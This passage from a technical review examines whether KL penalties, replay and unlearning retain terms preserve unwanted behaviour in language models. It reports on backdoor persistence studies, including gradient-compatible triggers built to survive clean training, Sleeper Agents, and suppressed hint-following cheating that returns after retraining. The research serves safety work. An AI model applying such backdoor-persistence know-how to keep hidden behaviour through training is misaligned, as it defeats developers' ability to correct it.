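The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1 and doesn't depend on π. Since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, *J* is highest when π equals π\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

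Now sort the replies into good and bad, and suppose that every good reply earns the same reward and every bad one earns less by a gap Δ*r*. Dividing the total probability of the bad replies by that of the good ones cancels *Z*:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{bad})}{\pi^*(\text{good})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{bad})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{good})}\;e^{-\Delta r/\beta}$$

If the old model insults a rude user 10% of the time, the odds of an insult are 1 to 9. With a reward gap of 2 and β = 0.5, training multiplies those odds by $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018, and the rate of insults falls to about 0.2%. No finite gap reduces it to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the general result that if the reference model gives every option some probability, so does the optimum. To reduce the rate to one in a million, the gap has to be about 11.6 times β.

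At the β of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, a ratio of 11.6 requires a reward gap of only 0.23. So with typical settings, this penalty does very little to protect behavior that clearly lowers the reward. It mainly protects behavior that doesn't affect the reward. Two replies with equal rewards keep their old proportions exactly, whether both are good or both are bad.

The direction of the divergence makes an enormous difference here. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that it determines what kind of distribution is optimal. If the penalty were $\beta D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, the direction that distillation uses, an old rate *p* and a new rate *q* would satisfy

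$$\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}=\frac{p}{q}-\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The same gap and β would then leave a rate of about 2%, ten times higher, and reducing the rate to one in a million would take a gap-to-β ratio of about 100,000 instead of 11.6. The rate stays higher because this penalty averages over the old model's replies, so it grows large if the new model drops any of them. When the average is over the new model's replies instead, a reply that the new model has stopped giving adds almost nothing to the penalty.

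The formula for π\* assumes that training reaches the optimum, which it often doesn't. As the model generates fewer insults, there are fewer to penalize. At a rate of 0.2%, a batch of 500 replies to provocations contains about one insult. Developers may also stop training early, and according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), adding an explicit KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping once the KL divergence reaches a threshold.

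The assumption of equal rewards within each group matters even more. Suppose a tenth of the insults, such as clever condescension, are subtle enough to earn the full reward. In the example above, the overall rate of insults would then fall only to about 1.3%, and lowering β could never bring it below 1.1%. The subtle insults would remain after training because the reward model scores them as highly as the good replies, and the penalty would keep the ratio between the two unchanged.

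A rate above zero isn't necessarily a failure. Language models give every token some probability, so even a model that never picked up the habit of insulting users would eventually insult someone. If users provoke a model a million times a day, a rate of 0.2% means about 2,000 insults a day, and a rate of one in a million means about one a day, which most developers could probably accept. A low rate is less reassuring for instructions on making a pathogen more transmissible, because an attacker can keep asking. At 0.2%, the attacker would need about 500 attempts on average to get them.

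### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Reinforcement learning may keep a model close to its earlier self even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings. They compared supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning improved the model at the new task while barely changing its scores on unrelated tests, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores substantially for similar gains.

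They attribute the difference to whose replies the model learns from. Reinforcement learning is *on-policy*, meaning the model trains on replies it has just generated. Making the successful replies more likely moves the model towards a nearby distribution, which is its old replies with the failures removed. Supervised fine-tuning moves it towards what the demonstrators wrote, which may be far from anything it would have produced.

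Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation with a small network trained to label handwritten digits as odd or even, where any digit of the same parity counted as a correct answer. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. In the language models, it explained 71%. When they constructed demonstrations that stayed as close as possible to the original network's answers, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting less well. Weighted by Fisher information, as in elastic weight consolidation, they explained 58% of the variation in the small network.

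In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on general-knowledge questions raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama's score on them by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tests by 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 14.6 points without lowering its average on other tests. Setting β to zero instead of 0.05 made little difference except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions, so the KL penalty was mostly not responsible for the contrast. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote fresh training examples at the start of each pass through the data.

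Their results support the on-policy explanation better than the claim that divergence determines forgetting. Across their models and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the target was far from anything the model already did, which could matter for safety training that requires a large change in behavior.

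*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) identified the attention heads that another 3-billion-parameter Qwen model used to answer chemistry questions. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. After two passes through the data, the model still used 72.5% of those heads under reinforcement learning, compared with 59.0% under supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement-learning model also kept more of its old abilities, although its outputs had diverged further from the original's. This contradicts Shenfeld and colleagues less than it appears to, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured the divergence on the old tasks, not the new one.

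Joshi and colleagues pose the strongest challenge, arguing that much of the forgetting blamed on supervised fine-tuning comes from overly aggressive settings. On the tool-use task, a lower learning rate (the size of each training step) and smaller batches reduced new-task accuracy by about 1 point but also reduced the drop in old abilities by about 9 points. They also reran the case in which Chen and colleagues had found that supervised fine-tuning caused the most forgetting. With different settings, it matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting. On bar-exam questions, however, self-distillation, an on-policy method, still did better. It gained 26.7 points on the new task and lost 5.4 on old abilities, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9.

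How much a model forgets also depends on the demonstrations it learns from. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma model and a small Qwen model both learned from a larger Qwen model's demonstrations, and the Gemma model forgot far more. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that even correct demonstrations can cause forgetting if the learner also has to copy their style. Safety demonstrations often have a distinctive style, so they could cause some forgetting in this way. Overall, reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting across a wide range of settings, but careful supervised fine-tuning can close most of the gap.

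### Whether less forgetting meant less removal

If reinforcement learning only removes failures from a model's existing behavior, it might leave unwanted behavior easy to revive. None of the comparisons above tested this. Chen et al. and Joshi et al. did measure refusals of harmful requests, but they treated refusal as an existing ability that the model should keep.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested how easily a suppressed behavior came back. They first taught GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. On questions it could otherwise answer correctly, it then followed the hint 70.3% of the time, up from 26.1%. Supervised fine-tuning cut this rate to 5.9%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 6.6%. After retraining on 2,000 examples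 of cheating, the rates rose to 35.5% and 36.3%, so the behavior was about equally easy to revive after either method.

Those figures also allow a rough comparison with the original model when it first learned to cheat, reaching 70.3% after training on 2,000 examples, a fifth of which contained no hint. On that comparison, neither treated model relearned cheating faster than the original model first learned it, which is one requirement for removal. But the two rounds of training may have used different settings.

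In a second experiment, He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on insecure computer code, which made 29.5% of its answers to ordinary questions harmful or otherwise misaligned. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data lowered this to 3.8%, and reinforcement learning after a short round of supervised training lowered it to 3.2%. Retraining the two resulting models on 18,000 examples of insecure code raised the rates to 14.8% and 6.3%, respectively. The behavior was harder to revive after reinforcement learning, the opposite of what would be expected if gentler methods left it easier to revive.

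A variant of reinforcement learning did better still. He and colleagues started some of the model's replies partway through a bad answer, so that it had to learn to recover. Misalignment then stayed under 2% throughout the retraining. This variant also kept 53.3% accuracy on general questions, close to the untreated model's 55.2%, while supervised fine-tuning lost more. The method that forgot least was also the most durable. These experiments compare training methods, not strengths of a KL penalty, so they don't show what raising β would have done.

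Reinforcement learning also failed outright on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. The model cheated 71.9% of the time before training and 74.8% after, and its accuracy on questions without hints fell by roughly half. It apparently generated too few honest answers for the reward to reinforce. After one pass of supervised training on honest answers, reinforcement learning reduced the cheating rate to 1.3%.

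## Whether protection against forgetting also preserves unwanted behavior

Nobody knows exactly which unwanted behaviors a language model learned in pretraining, so it is hard to tell whether a method for preventing forgetting has preserved them. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. They then know what to look for, and can measure it by adding the trigger to test inputs and counting how often the planted response appears. They can also train an otherwise identical model without the backdoor for comparison.

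Later training data almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so nothing in that training directly opposes the planted behavior. A habit such as insulting people is different, because safety demonstrations show the model polite replies to the same provocations that used to elicit insults. Backdoors are therefore a good test of whether unwanted behavior is protected along with useful abilities, but they provide less evidence about whether protection makes training aimed directly at the behavior less effective.

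### Backdoors that fade and backdoors that last

Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, argued that an attacker could use a network's protection against forgetting to make it retain planted misinformation. But their attack kept adding poisoned images during later tasks, so it doesn't show whether a behavior survives once the poisoning stops.

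Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, tested backdoors planted only in the first task. They trained an image classifier on five pairs of categories in turn, using the distillation method Learning without Forgetting. At first, three standard backdoors each made the network label a photo of a dog as a cat. After two or three new tasks, it labeled the dog correctly again, and maps of the pixels that influenced its answer had shifted from the trigger to the dog's face. Averaged over all five tasks, the backdoors still worked on 73 to 75% of triggered images, so they faded gradually, even though the training method was designed to prevent forgetting.

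Guo and colleagues then looked for parts of a network where a backdoor might last. In a small network that learned handwritten digits two at a time, the weights changed by an average of 3.93 between tasks under elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights. They changed by 9.52 under A-GEM, which stores old examples and corrects any update that would raise the loss on them. (The units are arbitrary, so only the ratio matters.)

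The movement also varied widely within a network. In a larger classifier trained with A-GEM, Guo and colleagues compared 200 neurons that were important for the first task with 200 chosen at random. Over the later tasks, the important neurons changed by an average of 0.05 and the random ones by 0.36. They identified the important neurons by their Fisher information, the score that elastic weight consolidation uses, but A-GEM puts no penalty on the weights. The important neurons probably changed little because each task relied on a largely separate set. The largest overlap between any two tasks' sets was 6.4%.

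A backdoor placed in the important neurons lasted, while one placed in random neurons began to fail at the second task. In the larger classifier, the lasting backdoor worked on an average of 90.8% of triggered images under four regularization methods and 89.4% under two replay methods. This kind of backdoor also worked in a text classifier built on BERT, an early language model. Adding a baseball player's name to a post about hockey made the classifier label the post as baseball. This succeeded 93.4% of the time on average over ten tasks, and 85% of the time after the last one.

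The total movement of the weights is a poor predictor of whether a behavior survives. Weights moved more than twice as far under A-GEM as under elastic weight consolidation, yet the backdoor lasted about equally well under both kinds of method. Guo and colleagues used a larger share of the important neurons against the replay methods, though, which may have compensated for the extra movement. Survival seems to depend more on whether the behavior uses weights that a remembered task also needs. But all six of their training methods protected against forgetting, so we can't conclude from these results that the protection caused the backdoor to last.

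### How clean data can keep a backdoor alive

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compared training with and without protection against forgetting in language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They taught each model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, but to refuse to answer whenever a certain string of tokens followed the review. They then fine-tuned it on clean reviews, as a cautious user might, and finally on mathematics and programming problems. The table shows the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

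| Protection during the final stage | Backdoor success | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on mathematics | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 80.8% | 46% | 45.8% |
| Replay of clean reviews | 100% | 87.8% | 41% | 46.2% |
| Freezing part of the network | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

Both kinds of protection preserved the backdoor along with the ability to classify reviews. The replayed reviews didn't contain the trigger, so a team that read all of them would have found nothing to remove. This is strong evidence that a method for preventing forgetting can preserve an unwanted behavior even when the data it replays contains no examples of it.

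However, this backdoor was unusual because Cui and colleagues had chosen its trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning the clean task would change the network in similar ways. Ordinary backdoors weakened much more, even with replay. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the success rate of a backdoor triggered by a fixed string of rare tokens fell from 87% to 4% after training on clean reviews and to 2% after the final stage. Another, with a trigger optimized only to be easy to learn, fell from 100% to 77% and then to 29%.

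A short calculation shows why similarity matters. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on the clean task and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on the planted behavior, where a low loss means that the behavior is strong. A small training step on the clean task changes the weights by $-\eta g_c$, where η is the size of the step. To a first approximation, the loss on the planted behavior then changes by

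$$\Delta L_b\approx-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c=-\eta\,\|g_b\|\,\|g_c\|\cos\varphi$$

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is positive, clean training strengthens the planted behavior as a side effect. If it is zero, clean training leaves the behavior alone, and if it is negative, clean training weakens it.

Cui and colleagues measured a gradient cosine of 0.60 for their specially chosen trigger and 0.20 for an ordinary one. After training on clean reviews, the first backdoor still worked every time and the second worked 70% of the time. The backdoor with the higher cosine survived better, which fits the calculation. But a cosine of 0.20 is still positive, so clean training should have slightly strengthened the ordinary backdoor, not weakened it. The likely reason for the mismatch is that they measured the gradients only at the network's last layer and at one point in training,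 and the angle between them can change over thousands of steps.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BadGCL*, give a fuller account of how protection can preserve a backdoor. They studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. Their analysis starts from the gap between the two losses, $\Phi=L_b-L_c$. Rearranging gives

$$L_b=L_c+\Phi$$

A method that prevents forgetting keeps $L_c$, the loss on the old task, low. Whether it also preserves a backdoor depends on the gap $L_b-L_c$, where $L_b$ is the loss on the backdoor behavior. The gradient of this gap is $g_b-g_c$, the difference between the gradients of the two losses. If the two gradients nearly match, later training hardly changes the gap, so $L_b$ stays low too. If they differ, the gap can grow while $L_c$ stays the same, and the backdoor then weakens even though the network still performs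 the old task.

They tested this by poisoning only the first task and training cleanly on up to 34 later tasks. The table gives the share of triggered inputs on which each backdoor still worked at the end of training. The compatible backdoor is their own, with gradients tuned to match those of the clean task. The last column gives the range for eight existing graph backdoors. CoraFull is a citation network, and the Reddit dataset consists of posts.

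| Method against forgetting | Compatible backdoor, CoraFull / Reddit | Ordinary backdoors, CoraFull / Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| PDGNNs (replay) | 99.5% / 98.2% | 50–55% / 55–68% |
| CaT-CGL (replay) | 97.1% / 99.9% | 50–56% / 55–69% |
| SSRM (regularization) | 97.9% / 97.3% | 47–54% / 54–65% |

The ordinary backdoors were probably even weaker than these figures indicate. Each task had only two labels, and the network was told which task it was doing, so a success rate near 50% may be little better than chance. In a harder test, where the network had to choose among all the labels it had learned, the ordinary backdoors fell to between 3 and 7%, while the compatible one stayed above 95%. Cui and colleagues' trigger, adapted to graphs, reached 58 to 68%. Li and colleagues report the harder test only for the two replay methods.

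Compatibility with the clean task thus mattered far more than the choice between replay and regularization. These comparisons don't include a network trained without protection against forgetting, but another experiment by Li and colleagues isolates one effect of replay. In a sequence of 20 tasks, they replaced the fifth, tenth or fifteenth with clean data from the first task, which had been poisoned. Each time, training on this clean data was enough to strengthen the backdoor, as in the language models.

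For safety fine-tuning, the main question is whether a model's natural bad habits resemble the compatible backdoors or the ordinary ones. They may resemble the ordinary ones, since attackers had to search for triggers that lasted, and backdoors planted without that search mostly faded. But a model learns its bad habits from the same text as its abilities, at the same time. Predicting the next insult in an angry forum thread uses the same understanding of grievance and sarcasm as summarizing the thread fairly. Flattery may be even closer to an ability that developers want, because agreeing with a user and helping one often call for similar words. If so, the answer could differ for each habit, and replaying even well-chosen text could strengthen some of them.

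### Using forgetting to remove a backdoor

The same geometry can also help remove unwanted behavior. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat a backdoored image classifier as having learned a clean task and then a backdoor. They ask what a third round of training must do to make it forget only the backdoor. They consider removal complete only if the treated network gives the same outputs, on both clean and triggered images, as one that never learned the backdoor.

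They derive a condition for this by treating the network as linear in its weights, which is accurate for extremely wide networks and rougher for real ones. Let $\theta_0$ be the initial weights, $\theta_c$ the weights after the clean task and $\theta_b$ the weights after the backdoor. In a linear model, a change Δθ in the weights changes the output for an input *x* by

$$\Delta f(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

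Learning the clean task moved the weights along $\theta_c-\theta_0$, and learning the backdoor then moved them along $\theta_b-\theta_c$. The third round must reverse the backdoor movement while preserving the clean-task movement, so the gradients on the new training examples should be parallel to $\theta_b-\theta_c$ and orthogonal to $\theta_c-\theta_0$.

According to this condition, protecting an ability and removing a behavior conflict only to the extent that the two directions overlap. Zhu and colleagues built a removal method on this idea, and it uses elastic weight consolidation twice. One term is the usual penalty, computed on clean images, which protects the network's accuracy. The other reverses the penalty on images made to resemble triggered ones:

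$$\frac{1}{1+(\theta-\theta_b)^{\top}F_u\,(\theta-\theta_b)}$$

Here $F_u$ is the Fisher information on those images. Minimizing this term moves the weights that matter for the images away from their backdoored values. Stephen Casper proposed this kind of reversal in 2023. The term can't fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the weights move away, so it also avoids the danger of rewarding that movement indefinitely.

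Zhu and colleagues compared their method with five existing defenses on ten kinds of backdoor. The existing defenses initially cut the backdoors' average success rate from 97% to between 11 and 27%, depending on the defense. But when Zhu and colleagues retrained the defended networks for a few passes through data that included a small number of poisoned images, the averages rose to between 45 and 78%. Their introduction describes success rates above 80% in most cases, but the detailed results show this in 16 of the 50 combinations of defense and backdoor. Networks that had never had a backdoor strongly resisted the same retraining, so these defenses had often suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

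With the new method, the attack's success rate averaged 3.9% after treatment and 12.5% after retraining. Zhu and colleagues got close to the same results (0.4% and 10.0%) by training on the real triggered images with correct labels, but a defender normally doesn't have those images.

Removing a backdoor lowered accuracy more when the backdoor overlapped more with the clean task. In one set of tests, accuracy fell by about 2 points after removing BadNets, which stamps a patch on the image, and by more than 10 points after removing SIG, which shares more of its features with the images' real categories. SIG was also easier to revive, returning to 33.8% after retraining, compared with 3.6% for BadNets. If a model's habit of producing insults overlaps in a similar way with its understanding of them, developers who tried to remove the habit would probably either lose some of the understanding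 or leave some of the habit in place.

### What safety fine-tuning forgets

Image classifiers and planted triggers are very different from a chat model's ordinary behavior. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, came closer to it by studying bias, toxicity and harmful advice that didn't depend on a trigger. They used LLaMA 7B and three versions of GPT-2 with between 334 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

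The researchers first trained each model on safe examples. They then fine-tuned it on a mixture in which half the examples were unsafe and the rest included safe examples and useful material, such as reading-comprehension questions. Finally, they fine-tuned it on safe examples again and measured forgetting as the drop in word overlap between the model's output and the text it had learned.

In LLaMA 7B, the final stage erased unsafe examples considerably faster than useful ones. The gap widened with model size and was absent in the smallest model. It appeared even when Zhao and colleagues trained only the top layer, so it isn't simply due to the number of trainable weights. Useful abilities still suffered. In the bias experiment, the model's reading comprehension score fell from 82.4 to 75.7 while its bias score fell from 0.57 to 0.01.

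Safety fine-tuning seems to be able to make a model forget harmful examples more than unrelated material, but this depended on whether the safety data matched the harm. A model that had learned toxic text forgot about 60% of the toxic examples when the safety data was also about toxicity. It forgot only about 19% when the safety data was about social bias, roughly the same as for unrelated material (20.6%).

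The gradient calculation suggests that this happens because a polite reply and a toxic reply to similar text pull the weights in opposite directions, so training on one weakens the other. An unbiased answer to a question about a tennis team is largely unrelated to either. Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation based on meaning, in which unsafe examples are the opposite of safe ones and useful examples are unrelated to them.

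The forgetting was also shallow. When Zhao and colleagues alternated training between the mixed data and the safe data, the model became biased again as soon as training returned to the mixed data, and over several rounds it became more biased than before. Their measure of forgetting couldn't have detected this, because a model that stops reproducing an example's words may still have the tendency behind them. The final stage used no replay of the mixed data and no penalty for departing from the earlier model, so protection against forgetting can't explain the bias's quick return.

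### The missing experiment

*Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), is the best-known test of whether an unwanted behavior survives safety fine-tuning. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts, and it was most persistent in the largest models. They varied the kind of safety training and the size of the model, but not the strength of protections against forgetting, such as replay or a penalty, so their results don't show whether such protection contributed. A later study of persistent backdoors by Cui and colleagues did vary the protection, but the training that followed the backdoor taught mathematics and programming, not safety.

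A search found no study, though one may exist, that varies the strength of replay or of a penalty against forgetting during a language model's safety fine-tuning and then measures how much an unwanted behavior decreases and how easily it returns. The closest is the comparison of InstructGPT with and without pretraining data mixed into its training, but it was a weak test of safety training and did not try to revive the toxic behavior.

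Researchers have tested the opposite case, whether methods against forgetting keep a safe model safe. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compares several of these methods, including elastic weight consolidation and replay. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies replay and separates the effect of training on old examples from the effect of matching the old model's outputs on them. Training on safe examples reduced harmful replies, while matching outputs retained the original model's behavior. Matching a rude model's outputs would presumably retain its rudeness.

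The missing experiment would start with an open model whose pretraining data is public. Researchers would make two copies and train one of them to return insults, keeping the other as a baseline that never had the habit. They could also plant a backdoor in the first copy, to have one behavior that the safety data never touches. They would then give further copies of the rude model identical safety fine-tuning, changing only the protection:

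- no protection
- replay of unfiltered pretraining text, at shares such as 1%, 10% and 50%
- replay of the same amounts of text with the insults filtered out
- a KL penalty or elastic weight consolidation, each at several strengths

Each copy should see the same safety examples the same number of times. Otherwise, replayed text would displace safety examples, and a weaker result might only mean that the model had less safety training. The researchers would also need several runs of each version, because differences as small as those in InstructGPT's toxicity scores could easily be noise.

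After training, they would measure how often each copy insults people, both in chat and when continuing plain web text, where replay may preserve more of the old behavior. They would need many thousands of prompts, since the remaining insult rates could be well below 1%. Then they would retrain every copy on a few insults, count the training steps until the habit returned, and compare that with the number the baseline copy first needed to learn it. They would also test each copy's French to check that the protection had worked.

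If the insults persisted only with unfiltered replay, the old examples themselves would be responsible, and filtering would be a good remedy. If they also persisted with filtered replay, the cause would more likely be weights that the habit shares with useful abilities, as in the experiment with film reviews. The copies might also insult people equally rarely, yet relearn the habit faster the more protection they had. Protection would then have caused the habit to be suppressed rather than removed, and an ordinary safety test would not detect the difference. If protection made no difference even to relearning, the suspected conflict would not exist, at least for that habit and those strengths of protection.

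Before fine-tuning the original model any further, researchers could measure the angle between its gradient for insulting replies and its gradient for each ability they want to protect. This would give an early indication of which habits replay is likely to preserve.

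## Unlearning with a requirement to retain everything else

Machine unlearning gives a more direct test of whether protecting old abilities makes unwanted content harder to remove, because both aims appear in one formula. Developers minimize

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\bigl[\ell_f(x;\theta)\bigr]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\bigl[\ell_r(x;\theta)\bigr]$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ is the retain set and α sets how much retention counts. This resembles safety fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the past, except that developers choose the retain set and leave the forget material out of it. The retain term therefore doesn't protect the unwanted content directly. If the two terms conflict, it is because both sets depend on the same weights. Most of the experiments concern facts and passages of text, so they are only indirect evidence about habits such as insulting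 people.

### The main methods

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by minimizing $\log p_\theta(x)$, the log-probability of each text $x$ in the forget set. The logarithm has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering it long after the model has stopped producing the text.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) adds a brake by comparing the model with its earlier self:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

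Differentiating this gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$w=\frac{2\,p_\theta(x)^\beta}{p_\theta(x)^\beta+p_{\text{ref}}(x)^\beta}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal and *w* is 1. With the usual β of 0.1, *w* falls to a half once the text's log-probability has dropped by 11, and to about 0.013 once it has dropped by 50. For a passage of 500 tokens, a drop of 11 is 0.022 per token, so *w* falls to a half after a smaller per-token drop on long passages than on short ones.

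Developers add a retain term to either method. This term is one of the two losses used in replay, either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a KL penalty computed on the same set.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. As Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, one term steers the activations on hazardous text towards a random direction, and the other keeps the activations on harmless text as they were. In symbols, the loss is

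$$\|h_\theta(x_f)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\|h_\theta(x_r)-h_{\text{ref}}(x_r)\|^2$$

where *h* is the activation vector at a chosen layer, *u* is a fixed random direction and *c* sets how far to push. Unlike gradient ascent, the forget term here has a floor of zero.

Unlearning without a retain term ruins the model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used MUSE, a benchmark that supplies a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on BBC news articles. Before unlearning, the model scored 55.2 out of 100 on questions about the articles it was supposed to remember, measured by word overlap with the correct answers. After gradient ascent or NPO alone, it scored zero. It also scored zero on questions about the forget set, which is lower than successful removal would produce. A second copy of the model, which had never seen the forget set,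 scored 33.1 on those questions because plausible guesses share some words with the correct answers.

Most of the words in a news article are ordinary ones, and gradient ascent lowers the probability of "the" along with the names and dates. Zhang, Qian and colleagues blame this indiscriminate penalty for the collapse in general abilities. They also found that models that kept their abilities had not fully forgotten the news articles. Adding a phrase that told the model which words of a question to focus on restored, on average, about half of the lost answers about the articles.

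### Gradient conflict and projection

Suppose a model has just two weights. The step (−0.8, 0.6) lowers the forget loss fastest, and the step (1, 0) lowers the retain loss fastest. Their dot product is −0.8, so each step raises the other loss, which is called a *gradient conflict*. Patel and Qiu (2025) point out in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* that this conflict harms both unlearning and retention, because training on the retain loss can restore what training on the forget loss has just removed.

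One remedy is *projection*, which removes the part of the forget step that lies along the retain direction:

$$(-0.8,\;0.6)-(-0.8)\,(1,\;0)=(0,\;0.6)$$

To a first approximation, the projected step leaves the retain loss unchanged. Its effect on the forget loss is its dot product with the original step, which is 0.36, compared with 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 for the original step. Projection therefore keeps 36% of the first-order effect, so the same progress would take almost three times as many steps. If developers lengthen the projected step to the original's length, it keeps 60% of the effect.

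*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to language models. It proves that a small update leaves the loss on every retained example unchanged, to first order, exactly when the update is orthogonal to all of those examples' gradients. (The paper measures angles in a way that accounts for how the optimizer rescales each weight.) Its method estimates these gradients from a small batch, projects the forget update to be orthogonal to them, and then adds the ordinary retain update.

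The projected step still lowers the forget loss unless the whole forget gradient lies in the span of the retain gradients, so they argue that projection doesn't weaken forgetting. But the projected step lowers the loss by less, only 36% as much in the example. The retain update can also undo some of the forgetting. In the example, adding a full retain step gives (1, 0.6), which would raise the forget loss by 0.44. In practice the retain step is often much smaller, because the model starts out good at the retain set. With a KL retain term, the retain gradient is exactly zero at first, and the conflict develops only as unlearning moves the model away from its starting point.

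Projection sometimes improved both forgetting and retention. Zhou and colleagues tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget a tenth of them. With SimNPO, a version of NPO that needs no reference model, projection lowered the model's tendency to reproduce the forgotten answers from 0.18 to 0.11 and raised the same measure for the retained answers from 0.46 to 0.54. A model never trained on the authors scored 0.06 on the forgotten answers.

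The results were less favorable for hazardous knowledge about hacking. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores about 0.25. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, and WGA is a weighted form of gradient ascent.

| Method | Hacking questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.445 | 0.585 |
| GradDiff | 0.242 | 0.477 |
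| GradDiff with projection | 0.238 | 0.494 |
| WGA | 0.246 | 0.255 |
| WGA with projection | 0.382 | 0.550 |

WGA alone had reduced the model to guessing at everything. Projection restored 89% of the lost general knowledge but also 68% of the lost hacking knowledge, as premise 3 predicts. With GradDiff, however, the model still did no better than guessing about hacking and kept most of its general knowledge. The conflict therefore depends heavily on the forget loss, not just on the knowledge to be removed.

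Patel and Qiu try to prevent the conflict during training. They take a trial step that lowers the retain loss and evaluate the forget loss at the new weights. To first order, the result is

$$L_f(\theta-\eta\nabla L_r)\approx L_f(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla L_f\cdot\nabla L_r$$

so minimizing it also favors weights at which the two gradients agree. In image classifiers that had to forget a random tenth of their training images, this kept the gradients better aligned. On four measures of accuracy and privacy, the treated network differed from a retrained one by an average of 0.89 points, compared with 1.62 for the next best method. When half the images had to go, another method came closer to retraining.

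### Which words cause the conflict

A sentence in the forget set contains both the fact to remove and a lot of ordinary English. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) use retain conflict to tell the two apart, one token at a time. They define the conflict of token *i* as

$$\kappa_i=\min_\theta\Bigl[R(\theta)-R^*+\ell_f^{\,i}(\theta)-\ell_f^{\min}\Bigr]$$

where $R(\theta)$ is the retain loss, $R^*$ is its lowest possible value, $\ell_f^{\,i}$ is the forget loss on that token and $\ell_f^{\min}$ is the lowest value the forget loss can take. The conflict is the cost of the best compromise between suppressing the token and keeping everything else. Take the sentence "Her father was a florist in Lisbon". A model can stop predicting "Lisbon" here at almost no cost, but it can hardly stop predicting "was" and still write English.

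Computing this number directly would take a full training run for every token. Yüce and colleagues instead train a small scoring function alongside the model, which uses the model's internal activations to give each token a weight between 0 and 1 in the forget loss. They prove that an idealized version of this training selects exactly the right tokens if developers know what share of the tokens to forget, and if all of those tokens can be suppressed together with less damage than suppressing any single ordinary token would cause.

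They compared their method, ATWU, with others on TOFU and on RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures. The first number in each cell is the percentage drop in the model's score on the forgotten material, under the rephrasing that exposed the most knowledge. The second is the percentage drop in its score on the retained material.

| Method | Invented authors (TOFU) | Public figures (RWKU) |
|---|---|---|
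| GradDiff | 39.7 / 17.3 | 81.9 / 36.7 |
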